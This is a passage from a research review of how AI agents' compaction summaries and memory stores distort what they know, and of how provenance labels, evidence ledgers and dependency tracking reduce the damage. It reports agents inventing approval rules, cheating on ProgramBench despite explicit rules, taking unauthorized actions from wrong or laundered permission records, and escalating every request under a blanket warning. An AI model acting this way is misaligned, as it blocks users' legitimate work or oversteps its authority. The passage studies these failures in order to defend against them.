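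Chu also looked for the origin of 64 invented restrictions from the development tasks. In 46 cases, the agent's earlier reasoning had already connected approval with the action, often tentatively, as in "Before publishing, I might need approval". One summary contained "Next steps: request approval to publish the draft on internal-wiki". But in 29 of the 46 cases, the software had removed the reasoning before the model wrote its summary, so the model couldn't have copied the guess from there and turned it into a rule. It may have made the same guess again.

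A vague instruction probably encouraged both guesses. The system prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one that limited the requirement to actions named in the rules or the user's request. In tests planned beforehand, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on the held-out ones. Agents requested the approvals they needed about as often as before. The new sentence was true in these tasks because the rules or the request named every necessary approval. In a workplace with unwritten rules, it might stop an agent from requesting approval it needs.

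### Why benchmark scores often survive compaction

Salle and colleagues found that frequent compaction often had little effect on agents' scores, which suggests that summaries don't regularly lead agents astray. They gave agents long research and programming tasks and forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest threshold and no more than about twice at the highest. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse with early compaction on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The study used only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting, so it could have missed small effects.

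Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agents' work staying on disk. An agent whose summary wrongly lists a component as finished can open the file and see the mistake. The shop agent could likewise count the cans, if something prompted it to look.

An agent can't recover a user's instructions in this way if they exist only in the conversation. In ProgramBench, agents have to rebuild a program from scratch, and the prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet or deriving the new program from the old one. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the last, so a rule rarely comes back once a summary omits it. The missing rules can't explain why agents began to cheat, though, because in these runs the cheating started before the first compaction.

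The pattern was similar in 44 coding sessions with real users. Summaries omitted 6.2% of the users' requirements about what to build, but about 36% of their instructions about how to work or what to leave alone.

These results concern omissions from summaries, whereas Min and Chen and Chu mainly studied what compressors add. An omission can also create a false statement, as when the summary kept Ben Mehta's approval but not its withdrawal. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to unsupported entries, since an unsupported entry that happens to be right doesn't lower the score.

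Compaction did more harm in AppWorld, where the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three attempts fell by 14 points. The very small context windows may explain part of this drop. The tasks also include actions that the agent can't undo. For example, it can't unsend a text that gave a friend the wrong list of movies, whereas a programming agent can reopen a file and correct it.

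## Which wording and labels a later reader heeds

An agent that continues from a summary has only the text to rely on, like a person judging someone else's account of an event. One way to protect the agent is to delete entries that have no source, as Min and Chen did. Another is to keep those entries but word or label them so that the next reader can tell a guess from a result. This helps only if the reader heeds the wording or label, and both people and models overlook many of these cues.

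### How people describe things they never saw

In *Qualities of the Unreal*, Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986) showed 175 students 20 slides of a traffic accident. About half saw a slide that included a yield sign. The others saw the same slide without the sign, and later answered a question that mentioned a car stopped at the yield sign. Of the 90 students who had seen the sign, 68 reported seeing it, as did 21 of the 85 who had only read about it. The students who reported seeing the sign then described it in writing.

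| Feature of the description | Students who saw the sign | Students who only read about it |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 18 words | 25 words |
| Included colour, shape or other sensory detail | 41% | 19% |
| Included the sign's position in the scene | 59% | 52% |
| Included the writer's own thoughts or attention | 3% | 29% |
| Included the purpose of the sign | 1% | 14% |
| Included a hedge, such as "I think" | 12% | 38% |

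The feature model predicts the differences in sensory detail and in references to the writer's thoughts. The misled students described a building that was really in the slides at about the same length as the other students did, so they were not just wordier people. Schooler and colleagues suspect that the misled students partly noticed how little they could picture and made up for it with explanation.

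A second experiment, with a stop sign and 177 high school students, gave similar results, although hardly anyone mentioned the sign's purpose. Among students who claimed to have seen the nonexistent sign, 58% of those whose question had mentioned its colour described it as red, compared with 38% of those whose question had mentioned only the intersection. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. If it is real, a suggestion can supply a detail whose absence would have shown that the memory was false.

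Schooler and colleagues next gave 16 new students 42 of the yield sign descriptions, half from real memories and half from suggested ones, and asked which writers had seen the sign. The students correctly classified 60% of the real ones and 59% of the suggested ones, where guessing would give 50%. They gave sensible reasons, mostly how confident the writer seemed and whether the description included sensory detail, but none mentioned length.

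A very simple rule would have done slightly better. Suppose a judge classifies every description with a hedge as suggested and every other description as real. By the percentages in the table, the judge gets 38% of the suggested descriptions right and 88% of the real ones:

(38% + 88%) / 2 = 63%

The rule still misses most of the false memories, because most of those descriptions contained no hedge. Part of the judges' difficulty therefore comes from the descriptions themselves.

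Hints about what to look for helped a little. Among 40 new judges, those given a list of the differences identified 60% of the suggested memories, compared with 50% for those without it, and both groups identified 63% of the real ones. With the stop sign descriptions, hints raised accuracy from 46% to 52% for suggested memories and from 48% to 57% for real ones, so judges with hints were right only about 55% of the time overall.

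### What a hedge can tell a reader

Hedges can also indicate which details in an honest person's account are less likely to be correct. In the study *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, 22 people watched a one-minute film of a staged stabbing and answered questions about it straight afterwards. The researchers analysed 478 of their statements and found that incorrect ones contained more hedges. According to the fitted model, a statement was about 85% likely to be correct with no hedge, 75% with one and 61% with two.

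Hedges predicted errors even after the researchers accounted for long pauses and the witnesses' own confidence ratings. Deleting every "I think" and "maybe" from the transcript therefore removes evidence about which details to trust. The sample was small, though, and the witnesses had no time to forget or to rehearse their answers.

A hedge that a model writes may be less informative than one from a person. In the word-pair test by Ranjan and colleagues, models' confidence after a delay was almost unrelated to whether they were right. But many remarks in an agent's memory come from people, and the agent can at least record when a user was unsure.

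### How stored notes lose their doubts

Memory products read a conversation, pick out what seem to be lasting facts and store them for later sessions. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two, Mem0 and LangMem, on conversations that mention early on that Alice has been promoted to admin and then move on to other subjects. By the time an agent has to decide on Alice's access requests, her clearance is "viewer", a lower level.

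When the conversation included the change, both products stored the lower clearance, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change had happened elsewhere, both products kept the promotion, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

Neither product could have recorded a change that was missing from its input, but either could have shown how old its information was. Mem0's entry dated the promotion to around June 19, 2026, so Kwon's claim that the stored facts carry no trace of their age is not quite right. LangMem stored "last week", which was out of date a week later. The agent acted on both entries, so a date in the text was not enough to stop it from treating the promotion as current.

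Kwon also claims more broadly that memory products turn hedged remarks into flat facts. The main test supports this only weakly, because its five remarks were casual but not hedged. In one, the speaker complains about a broken coffee machine and adds that "Alice made admin last Friday". A product that simply records that Alice was promoted has changed the remark's tone but hardly its certainty.

A smaller test of a third product, Zep, did use explicit hedges, with 12 invented people for each wording. Zep never stored a remark that someone was "probably an admin" as plain fact. But it turned 11 of 12 rumours of a promotion into plain statements, and it left out the speaker in all 12 claims that were attributed to someone. It kept the original message alongside the new entry, so a careful reader could still have found the original wording.

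*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence. The researchers built 350 pairs of customer service conversations in which the same claim comes from different sources. In one pair, the user gives their home city as Asterhaven in the first conversation. In the second, the city appears only in a third-party report inside a tool result, and the user never confirms it. The researchers then had seven models write memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from memory products.

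The models left out 74.0% of the claims that the user had not endorsed. They stored 8.2% with the source or the doubt intact and 17.8% as plain facts, so about two-thirds of the claims they kept had lost both. Zhan and colleagues call this "authority collapse", because the stored claim appears to permit more than its source did. It occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. In the other, the model kept none of the claims.

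Better instructions to the memory writer reduce the problem. When Zhan and colleagues required models to keep a claim, the models stored it as a plain fact in 55.8% of cases. The rate fell to 9.9% when the instructions also required them to preserve who had made the claim and how certain it was. With these added instructions, the rate was 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro but 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini.

Kwon tried a similar instruction to keep any hedge in the stored statement. With the resulting notes, an agent wrongly granted 10% of requests instead of 45%, and it more often referred the decision to someone else. It still decided correctly every time after plain, authoritative statements, so the instruction did not make every note sound doubtful.

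### Words that change an agent's decision

Keeping the original wording is useful only if the next model responds to it. To test this, Kwon put different versions of the same false note into an agent's prompt, without a memory product. Alice's real clearance was "viewer", but every version gave it as "admin". The agent could grant a request, deny it or escalate it to someone else for a decision. The table shows the share of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted.

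| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same claim, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same claim, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
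| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Because of how the study was designed, any agent that acted on the false clearance would wrongly grant 81% of requests. The five identical figures in the top row are therefore not separate findings, and only departures from 81% are informative.

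Attributing the claim to a user made a clear difference to one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The "system of record" row shows that citing an impressive but false source did not make any model trust the claim less. The row can't show whether such a source makes a claim more persuasive, because trust in the bare statement was already at the test's maximum.

Most expressions of doubt had a large effect, and greater reluctance to grant requests doesn't fully explain it. Kwon also tested the reverse case, in which Alice was an admin but the note listed her as a viewer. Three models wrongly denied every request when the note expressed no doubt. When it did express doubt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama escalated the requests instead, while GPT-4o mini still denied them.

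"Probably" was less reliable in another task, where the agent approved expenses from a budget that the note overstated. When the note gave the figure without a hedge, every model wrongly approved 38% of requests, again the maximum. When the note put the budget at "probably around" that figure, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly approved only 5%, but the other four models still wrongly approved between 30% and 38%. Perhaps the models treat a rough budget figure as good enough to act on, but not a probable clearance. Stating that nobody had reconciled the figure worked on all five models in this task too.

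"Reportedly" is the most troublesome word in the table because it looks like a careful way to record hearsay. The models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, and Kwon searched it for signs that they had registered the word. GPT-4o mini and Llama showed none in the 19 grants examined for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out in 18 of its 19 that the clearance came from memory and not from a verified source, but granted the requests anyway. Written reasoning doesn't always show what determined a decision, but these results suggest that a model can identify a reason for doubt and still not act on it.

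Other markers of hearsay had no consistent effect either. "I heard" prevented every wrong grant by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none by Llama. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the tests, wrongly granted an average of 5% of requests across three kinds of hearsay, compared with 27% to 54% for the five models in the table. More capable models may therefore depend less on the wording.

For the shop agent, these results favour a note such as "60 cans due Thursday, delivery never checked" over "60 cans reportedly in storage". The first note makes the missing check part of the claim. It also doesn't state that the cans are in storage, a claim that a later reader might repeat without "reportedly".

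### Warnings that apply to everything

An obvious shortcut is to leave the stored fact unchanged and tag it. Kwon added a remark in parentheses saying that the entry came from an earlier record and that nobody had verified it. The table gives the access agent's results, first with notes that overstated the person's clearance and then with correct notes.

| Model | Wrong note, no tag: wrongly granted | Wrong note with tag: wrongly granted | Correct note with tag: needlessly escalated |
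|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The two models that heeded the tag when the note was wrong also hesitated most when the note was right. The tag was the same in both cases, so they couldn't use it to tell which notes were right.

A stronger warning said the note was unreliable and told the agent to escalate any decision that depended on it. All five models then stopped wrongly granting requests. They also escalated every request when the note was correct, even though they had decided all of these correctly without a warning. The models were following the instruction, but Kwon calls this behavior abdication.

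The placement of the doubt may also matter. In the budget task, GPT-4o mini wrongly approved no requests when the claim itself was that the figure had never been reconciled. When similar words appeared in parentheses after a plain figure, it wrongly approved 66% of requests, the same as without them. Kwon attributes this to how easily a model can separate a tag from its statement and then act on the statement. This is plausible, but the two tests used different sets of requests and slightly different wording, so they don't isolate the effect of placement.

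A second source restored correct decisions. Kwon gave three of the models access to a staff directory that listed Alice's true clearance, and told them to check the memory against it. They made no wrong grants, escalated nothing, and still granted requests when the directory confirmed the note. The agent also followed the directory when the note came without any warning. However, the directory was always right, and Kwon told the models in the prompt that it was authoritative. The result shows that models will use a better source when they have one, but the experiment didn't test whether they can choose well between two doubtful sources.

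Kwon is an independent researcher working alone, and all the scenarios are artificial and small. They show that particular wordings can change a decision, but not how often stale or reworded notes cause problems in real use.

### Labels that come with a rule

Zhan and colleagues had much more success with labels. In their test of actions, they gave each of seven models a stored claim and a customer's request that lacked a necessary detail, such as the home city. Using the stored detail was correct if the user had supplied or endorsed it, and unauthorized otherwise. The table gives averages across the models.

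| What came with the stored claim | Unauthorized actions | Authorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The source, as part of the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| A general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The most restrictive label, on every claim | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The correct label and the source in the wording | 2.7% | 53.9% |

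A useful label lowers the first percentage without lowering the second. Only the correct labels made the models selective. Stating the source in the wording helped only slightly, which agrees with Kwon's results. The general warning and the uniform label inevitably reduced right and wrong actions equally, because the model read the same text whether the action was right or wrong. This was also true when the claim had no label or warning.

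Zhan and colleagues also tested a way to assign these labels automatically. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories. Qwen3.7-Max then reread the original conversation and picked the message that best established each memory. Ordinary code labeled the memory by the role of that message's sender, using "Authorized" for the user, "Attested" for the assistant and "Unendorsed" for a tool. Gemini later acted on the memories.

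Without labels, the agent took 59 unauthorized actions in 350 cases (16.9%). With labels, it took none and completed 140 authorized actions, one more than without them. On the 70 cases reserved for a final test, unauthorized actions fell from 10 to none, but with so few cases the true rate with labels could still be a few percent. Only about 40% of authorized actions succeeded in either condition, partly because the stored memories often omitted necessary details, which labels can't supply.

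The zero also depends on the choice of model. The researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Pro because it had responded well to labels in earlier tests. GPT-5.4 mini took the unauthorized action in 33.1% of cases even when a plainly worded claim had the correct label.

### Why labels worked in one study and not the other

The two studies agree more than their main results suggest. Kwon's tag described the note but included no instruction for handling it, whereas Zhan and colleagues defined each label and attached a rule. For example, an "Unendorsed" claim could serve as evidence but could not fill in a protected detail without the user's confirmation. In their study, the agent could also ask the user a question instead of acting. The models in Kwon's study also followed a rule when one was attached to the warning.

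That rule produced blanket refusal because it applied to every note. The uniform label in the test by Zhan and colleagues had much the same effect, cutting authorized actions to 5.1%. Their correct labels varied from claim to claim, so they gave the agent new information. A tag marking an entry as unchecked could be equally useful if it appeared only on unchecked entries.

Other differences may have contributed. Zhan and colleagues mostly tested newer, more capable models, and they scored actions by the same policy that determined the labels, so an agent that followed the labels was right by definition. Nobody seems to have run the most direct comparison, which would give the same models the same labels with and without the rule.

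Labels based on authority also don't show how strong an entry is as evidence. In this benchmark, a tool result gets the most restrictive label because a tool can't establish what the user wants. But a tool's count is the best evidence available of whether 60 cans are in the storeroom, and the user's permission is irrelevant to that question. The shop agent would need labels that show what each entry can establish, and "Authorized" would be the wrong label for a delivery that somebody had only approved.

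### When the label itself is wrong

The labelling model in that study could reread the whole conversation. An agent on a long task often can't, and has to update its labels from its previous notes and whatever has happened since. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested how well this works. Seven models kept records of who was allowed to do what in invented cases from purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, in which nobody was trying to deceive the agent. Another model then acted on the records without seeing the history.

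In one case, a manager lets an employee buy lunches and coffee from a supplier, up to $6,000, and later narrows the permission to lunches. The company's purchasing system then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model maintaining the records adds this category to the permission, although the listing doesn't authorize any purchases. The acting model later places a $6,000 order for reception refreshments.

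The records had separate fields for each permission and identified their sources. When a model wrote them once, from the full history, agents carried out an average of 0.8% of unauthorized requests. But the format did not prevent recording errors when the model updated the records step by step. The average then rose to 27.7%, compared with 14.9% for step-by-step notes in ordinary prose.

The acting models almost always followed the records. When a record wrongly permitted an action, the models took it in 99.0% of trials, but they did so in only 1 of 390 when Cerruti and colleagues repeated the requests with a correct record. Switching to another acting model made almost no difference, unsurprisingly, since none of them had access to the original history. The researchers had also chosen only models that made no mistakes with correct records.

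Cerruti and colleagues checked sources with a filter that deleted any record citing someone who had no power to grant permission. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the filter also deleted valid permissions that mentioned such a person alongside the one who granted them. Some errors remained because the record cited the right person but misstated what that person had allowed, or omitted that they had withdrawn permission.

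Instructing the models to record only what an authorized person had granted reduced unauthorized actions from 26.6% to 8.5% in purchasing and from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance, without blocking more legitimate ones. In cybersecurity, however, it raised unauthorized actions from 10.5% to 20.4%. The main problem there was that valid changes failed to reach the records, and with the instruction the models produced more updates that the software rejected as malformed.

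Cerruti and colleagues also added a line to the history after each request, stating what the agent had decided. Over three rounds, the models created 171 permission records that cited only these lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. The models had treated the agent's account of its own actions as evidence of what it was allowed to do. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, but legitimate ones ended 14.3 points below the comparison group, and the researchers could not fully explain why. The 171 records identified the agent's own log as their source, so software could have found them by checking the source field.

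## How to build a record that separates plans, attempts and results

Models don't consistently follow the labels in an agent's notes, but a rule enforced by the software works regardless. If the software accepts an observation only with a tool result attached, the agent can't record a guess as an observation, however confidently it is worded. Databases have used a similar principle for decades.

### The write-ahead log

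Databases often make several changes that belong together. To move $100 from account A to account B, a database lowers one balance and raises the other, and a power cut between the two steps would lose the money. Most databases prevent this with a write-ahead log, a file in which the software describes each change before making it. Mohan and colleagues at IBM published the best-known version, ARIES, in 1992. A simplified log of the transfer looks like this:

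| Line | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | Transfer 7 starts |
| 2 | Transfer 7 changes A from $500 to $400 |
| 3 | Transfer 7 changes B from $200 to $300 |
| 4 | Transfer 7 commits |

The log is useful because of the order in which things are written to disk. A line describing a change must reach the disk before the change, and the commit must reach the disk before the database reports that the transfer succeeded. After a crash, the software reads the log. If it finds line 4, it makes sure that both new balances are in place. If it finds lines 2 and 3 but no commit, it restores the old balances, even if both changes had already reached the disk.

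An agent's software can do something similar by recording each tool call before running it and adding the result afterwards. But an agent can't unsend an email the way a database can restore an old balance. If the software crashes after sending the shop agent's order but before saving the confirmation, the log contains an attempt without a result, and the outcome is unknown. The agent has to check the sent mail before trying again, because if it assumes that the attempt failed and resends the order, the shop may receive 120 cans.

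A database can also complete its own transfers, because writing the commit makes them final. The shop agent can't put cans on a shelf by writing an entry, so the entry that closes an order has to come from outside the agent, for example from a stock count.

### Claims that must point to evidence

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, applied a rule about evidence to memories of conversations. Their system, MEMIR, divides a conversation into pages and then into spans, which are verbatim pieces of text. A language model adds retrieval cues, such as names, times and short labels for events. These help the system find things but don't count as facts. The model then writes claims, each a single sentence that can be understood alone. Every cue or claim x has to satisfy

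sup(x) ≠ ∅ and sup(x) ⊆ S

where S is the set of stored spans and sup(x) is the set of spans that x cites. Each claim must therefore cite at least one span, and it can't cite another claim instead. This prevents an old guess from serving as the source for a new one, as it could in the summaries that Min and Chen studied.

When a question arrives, the system searches claims, spans and cues. It replaces each span or cue it finds with the claims linked to it, and discards those with no linked claims. It bundles each claim with its evidence, and a model selects the most useful bundles. The system then calls the model again to answer from these bundles, with an instruction to report insufficient evidence if they don't settle the question. In one example, a plan for 3 p.m. was later moved to 4 p.m. The search found both versions, and the system answered from the later one while keeping the earlier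 one as history.

Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR on BEAM-100K, a benchmark with 400 questions about 20 long dialogues. MEMIR had the highest score in all ten categories, though its lead varied.

| Category | MEMIR | Next best system |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 48.3 | 40.7 |
| Declining to answer when the dialogue lacks the answer | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| Resolving contradictions | 32.3 | 20.6 |
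| Putting events in order | 28.6 | 25.1 |
| Following instructions | 65.6 | 64.5 |

If the categories are equal in size, the second row corresponds to 15 and 10 correct refusals out of 40. MEMIR would have answered 25 questions it should have declined, despite the rule about evidence and the instruction to report when evidence was insufficient.

MEMIR did not lead on every part of LoCoMo, an older benchmark of ten dialogues. On questions that combine several facts, a model acting as judge gave it 70.2, behind four other systems, the best of which scored 74.8. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning across claims still depends on the answering model. On BEAM-100K, MEMIR's average falls sharply, to about 30, when the smaller Qwen3-14B replaces GPT-4.1 mini.

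They also removed, one at a time, the claims, the cues, the step that replaces search hits with claims, and the bundles, and reported a loss each time. None of these tests kept the claims and dropped only the requirement to cite a span, so they don't show how much that requirement contributes.

The rule is also weaker than it may appear, because it requires a citation but no check that the cited text supports the claim, and the same model writes both the claim and the citation. Jin and colleagues also instruct the model to record "the underlying fact" rather than claims about who said something. A colleague's remark that Alice has been promoted would become a claim that she has been promoted, and only the attached span would show who said so. MEMIR doesn't have separate types for plans and completed events, since one kind of cue covers both. The benchmarks consist of dialogues, so they don't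 test whether MEMIR can keep track of an agent's own actions.

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system that records origins in more detail. Each item has a timestamp, a pointer to its evidence and one of five origins, such as dialogue or inference. The system keeps curated facts, which fixed code copies from the user's notes, separate from a model's inferences. When it answers a question, it may cite only items it opened while searching.

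Zhu and Wu claim that this structurally excludes fabrication, but software can enforce only one of the two parts of their definition. It can check whether the system opened an item before citing it, but judging whether the item supports the answer requires interpretation, and a model can open the right note and misread it.

The system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about past conversations, compared with 94.9% for the next best system. The difference is about four questions in a single run. Zhu and Wu work for the system's developer, took their rivals' scores from published reports, and did not test how much the records of origin contribute. Scores can also vary widely between papers. Mem0, a rival product, scored 92.5% on the LoCoMo benchmark in their comparison, but between 47.9% and 71.4%, depending on the type of question, in Jin and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1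 mini.

### Entries that software writes

In *CivicBench*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter design on agents that use tools. The agents answered 400 questions about public records from four American cities, such as where water and sewer complaints had risen most. In this design, called Task-State Memory, fixed code writes an evidence ledger from the tools' results, so the model doesn't decide what counts as an observation.

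Each entry lists the file and data fields it came from, the place and period it covers, and the step at which the code created it. A file the task allows the agent to use counts only as a permitted input until a tool has read it. If a tool call fails, its entry gets the status "rejected" and can't support a claim. The code compares two entries only when they concern the same thing, place and period. It marks unresolved disagreements as conflicts and replaced entries as stale, without deleting either. Once the ledger is in use, the model sees a short extract before each decision, showing relevant evidence and any open requirements.

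For eight of nine models, agents scored higher with the ledger than with their full history, by margins unlikely to be chance. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ninth model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had the highest score without the ledger and gained only 0.02. The ledger agents kept only their last two tool exchanges in full, so some of the benefit may come from a shorter context. The researchers also used this benchmark while choosing their design, so the results probably favour the ledger.

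Keeping a ledger was not enough by itself. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score fell from 0.36 to 0.23 when the researchers kept the ledger but stopped showing the model the extract.

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead separates an agent's notes by purpose. A second model keeps a private progress report, a store of requirements and verified facts, and a store of attempts with their outcomes. It reminds the working agent of an entry when it judges the entry relevant to the next step. With Claude Opus 4.6 keeping the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of command-line tasks, compared with 37.6% alone. This doesn't show that the separate stores caused the gain, because the agent also received well-timed reminders from a stronger model. The note-keeping model could also still file an unfinished attempt as a verified fact.

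### What one wrong record costs

Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage a single bad entry can do in *StateWise*. They gave a coding agent 150 tasks with stored records about the project, then changed one record and kept everything else the same. In one example, a record wrongly lists a shared branch of the code as unprotected, and the agent tries to overwrite the branch's history.

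| Condition | Correct and safe outcome | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| One wrong record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| The same record deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| One wrong record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

Deleting the record prevented most of the unsafe actions but restored little of the lost performance, because the agent needed the information. Pruning doubtful entries can therefore remove information the agent needs. Losing a to-do item that the agent can work out again from the user's request does less harm than losing a fact about the project.

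StateWise repairs the record instead. Before an action with outside effects, it temporarily changes or removes each relevant entry and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the action depended on that entry. StateWise then checks the entry with a read-only tool or, if the entry is about what the developer wants, asks the developer. It corrects a wrong entry, keeps the old value and the new evidence, and has the agent plan again. In tests of four tasks in a row, a repair made during the first task usually carried over to the later ones, and agents completed 92.7% of those later tasks correctly.

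The result in the last row is higher than the result with a correct record and no StateWise, so StateWise must do more than undo the planted error. Its extra checks and questions probably help with other mistakes too. The test conditions also made repair easier, because each test contained one planted defect, the researchers supplied the tools that could check it, and a simulated developer answered questions.

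Simpler measures worked less well in a similar set of 150 cases. When told to refresh its information from the current project, the agent did so in 105 cases, but it reached a correct and safe outcome in only 42% of all 150. Peng and colleagues also tried screening memories by their origin, though an entry from a trustworthy source can still be out of date. In the four-task tests, agents using this method completed 1% of the later tasks correctly, no better than agents given the wrong record and no protection.

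### Recording what a result depends on

A true observation can stop being a good guide when something else changes. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software library that passed a security check. The library uses a model signed with a certain key. Weeks later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. The old note that the library passed was accurate, but the library would now fail, and neither the note nor the user's message links the library to the key.

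In their simulated world, an object v passes only if it is sound itself and everything it directly depends on, u₁ to uₙ, also passes:

pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so v fails if anything in the chain fails. The Tether system adds a field to each stored verdict that lists the exact versions the verdict depends on. The model fills in this field when it records the verdict, since the dependencies are likely to be in view then. It may record a pass only if the checking tool returned one. Later, whenever the agent consults its memory, ordinary code follows the dependencies through the whole store. If the code finds a failure or a newer version, it shows the old pass as unsettled, and the agent has to check again.

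| Memory | Failing objects published when the fault lay in a dependency | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 4.05 |
| Verdicts without dependencies | 62% | 1.08 |
| Verdicts with dependencies (Tether) | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Tether therefore needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything, and was almost as safe. An agent that distrusted every earlier pass after any failure was equally safe, but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

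These figures come from conversations in which users stated a dependency in the same session as the check. The agent published 9.4% of failing objects when the dependency came up in an earlier session and 22.1% when it came up later. Missing links caused most of these errors. Across all these timings, the agent published 1 of 370 failing objects whose chain was complete in memory and 40 of 81 whose chain had a gap. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, left out more links and failures, and the agent published 30% of failing objects even when users stated everything together.

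The researchers also tried saving the "unsettled" status in memory instead of recalculating it each time. Unsafe publications rose from 0.3% to 2.0%, because models that later updated the memory read values that no conversation had stated and missed more of the real failures. Keeping a software-calculated status separate from the entries it is based on is safer.

### The 60 cans as typed entries

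A record of the shop agent's week could use the same ideas. Suppose every entry has a kind, an author, evidence, a time and a status, and the agent counts the stock on Friday before promising anything. The table shows the record after that count.

| No. | Entry | Kind | Author | Evidence | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 60 cans | Plan | Agent | Task list | Tue 9:00 | Open |
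| 2 | Email an order for 60 cans | Attempt | Agent | Tool call, for plan 1 | Tue 9:01 | Result in 3 |
| 3 | Message sent | Observation | Mail tool | The tool's confirmation | Tue 9:01 | Current |
| 4 | 60 cans due Thursday | Inference | Agent | Entry 3 and the usual delivery time | Tue 9:02 | Overdue |
| 5 | 60 cans in storage | Inference | Agent | Entry 4 | Thu 9:00 | Contradicted by 7 |
| 6 | Count the cans | Attempt | Agent | Tool call | Fri 10:00 | Result in 7 |
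| 7 | 12 cans in storage | Observation | Stock scanner | The scanner's output | Fri 10:01 | Current |

The model writes plans and inferences, but only the software can create an observation. The software writes entry 2 before it runs the mail tool and entry 3 when the result arrives. On Thursday, when the agent tries to record "60 cans in storage" as an observation, the software rejects it because no tool result about the storage room exists. The agent can still save the sentence as an inference from entry 4, marked "unchecked" until the count contradicts it. When the agent reads that entry on Friday, the software returns it with its original kind and author, so retrieving it through the memory tool can't turn it into an observation.

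Only entry 7 may support a statement about what is in storage, and only for Friday at 10:01. A signed delivery note would establish that cans arrived, but not that they were still there a day later. Between counts, the agent can calculate

expected stock = last count + deliveries since − sales since

If an agent counted 20 cans on Monday, has since sold 8 and has no delivery note, it should expect 12 to be left. This is still an inference, since someone may have broken or stolen a can, but both numbers used to calculate it come from observations.

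The agent should look again if a delivery is overdue, an attempt has no result, or something has happened that could change the last count, but it doesn't need to count before every sale. It should also look before any action that would be hard to reverse and depends on an unchecked inference. Friday's promise of 50 cans is such an action, and the agent wouldn't make it after counting only 12. A developer has to decide in advance which actions are hard enough to reverse to need this check, because the record doesn't contain that judgement.

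Researchers have tested the parts of these rules separately, but nobody has tested this format. The format also needs a tool that can check the storage room. Without one, entry 5 would stay unchecked, and the agent would have to ask a person or tell the customer that the delivery is unconfirmed.

### Costs and failures

Structured records take extra work to write, but they don't always make the agent's context longer. In the tests on city records, the ledger reduced DeepSeek V4 Flash's token use by 11.4% and raised Grok 4 Fast's by 1.6%. Both took about five seconds longer per task. Some other models finished fewer tasks with the ledger. GLM-5.2, for example, finished 40% instead of 52%. In Agent Zero Memory, a question on LongMemEval took 6 to 21 seconds and cost 0.2 to 5.2 cents, depending on the model.

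A more serious problem is that a model can fill in the fields wrongly. Examples include Tether's missing links and the permission records that Cerruti and colleagues had models update step by step. Software can avoid this kind of error by copying fields from a tool call, but code can also be wrong. In the ledgers from the DeepSeek runs, 3 of 1,429 entries that should have traced back to a file failed the check because the code had recorded a list of available files as if the agent had read them.

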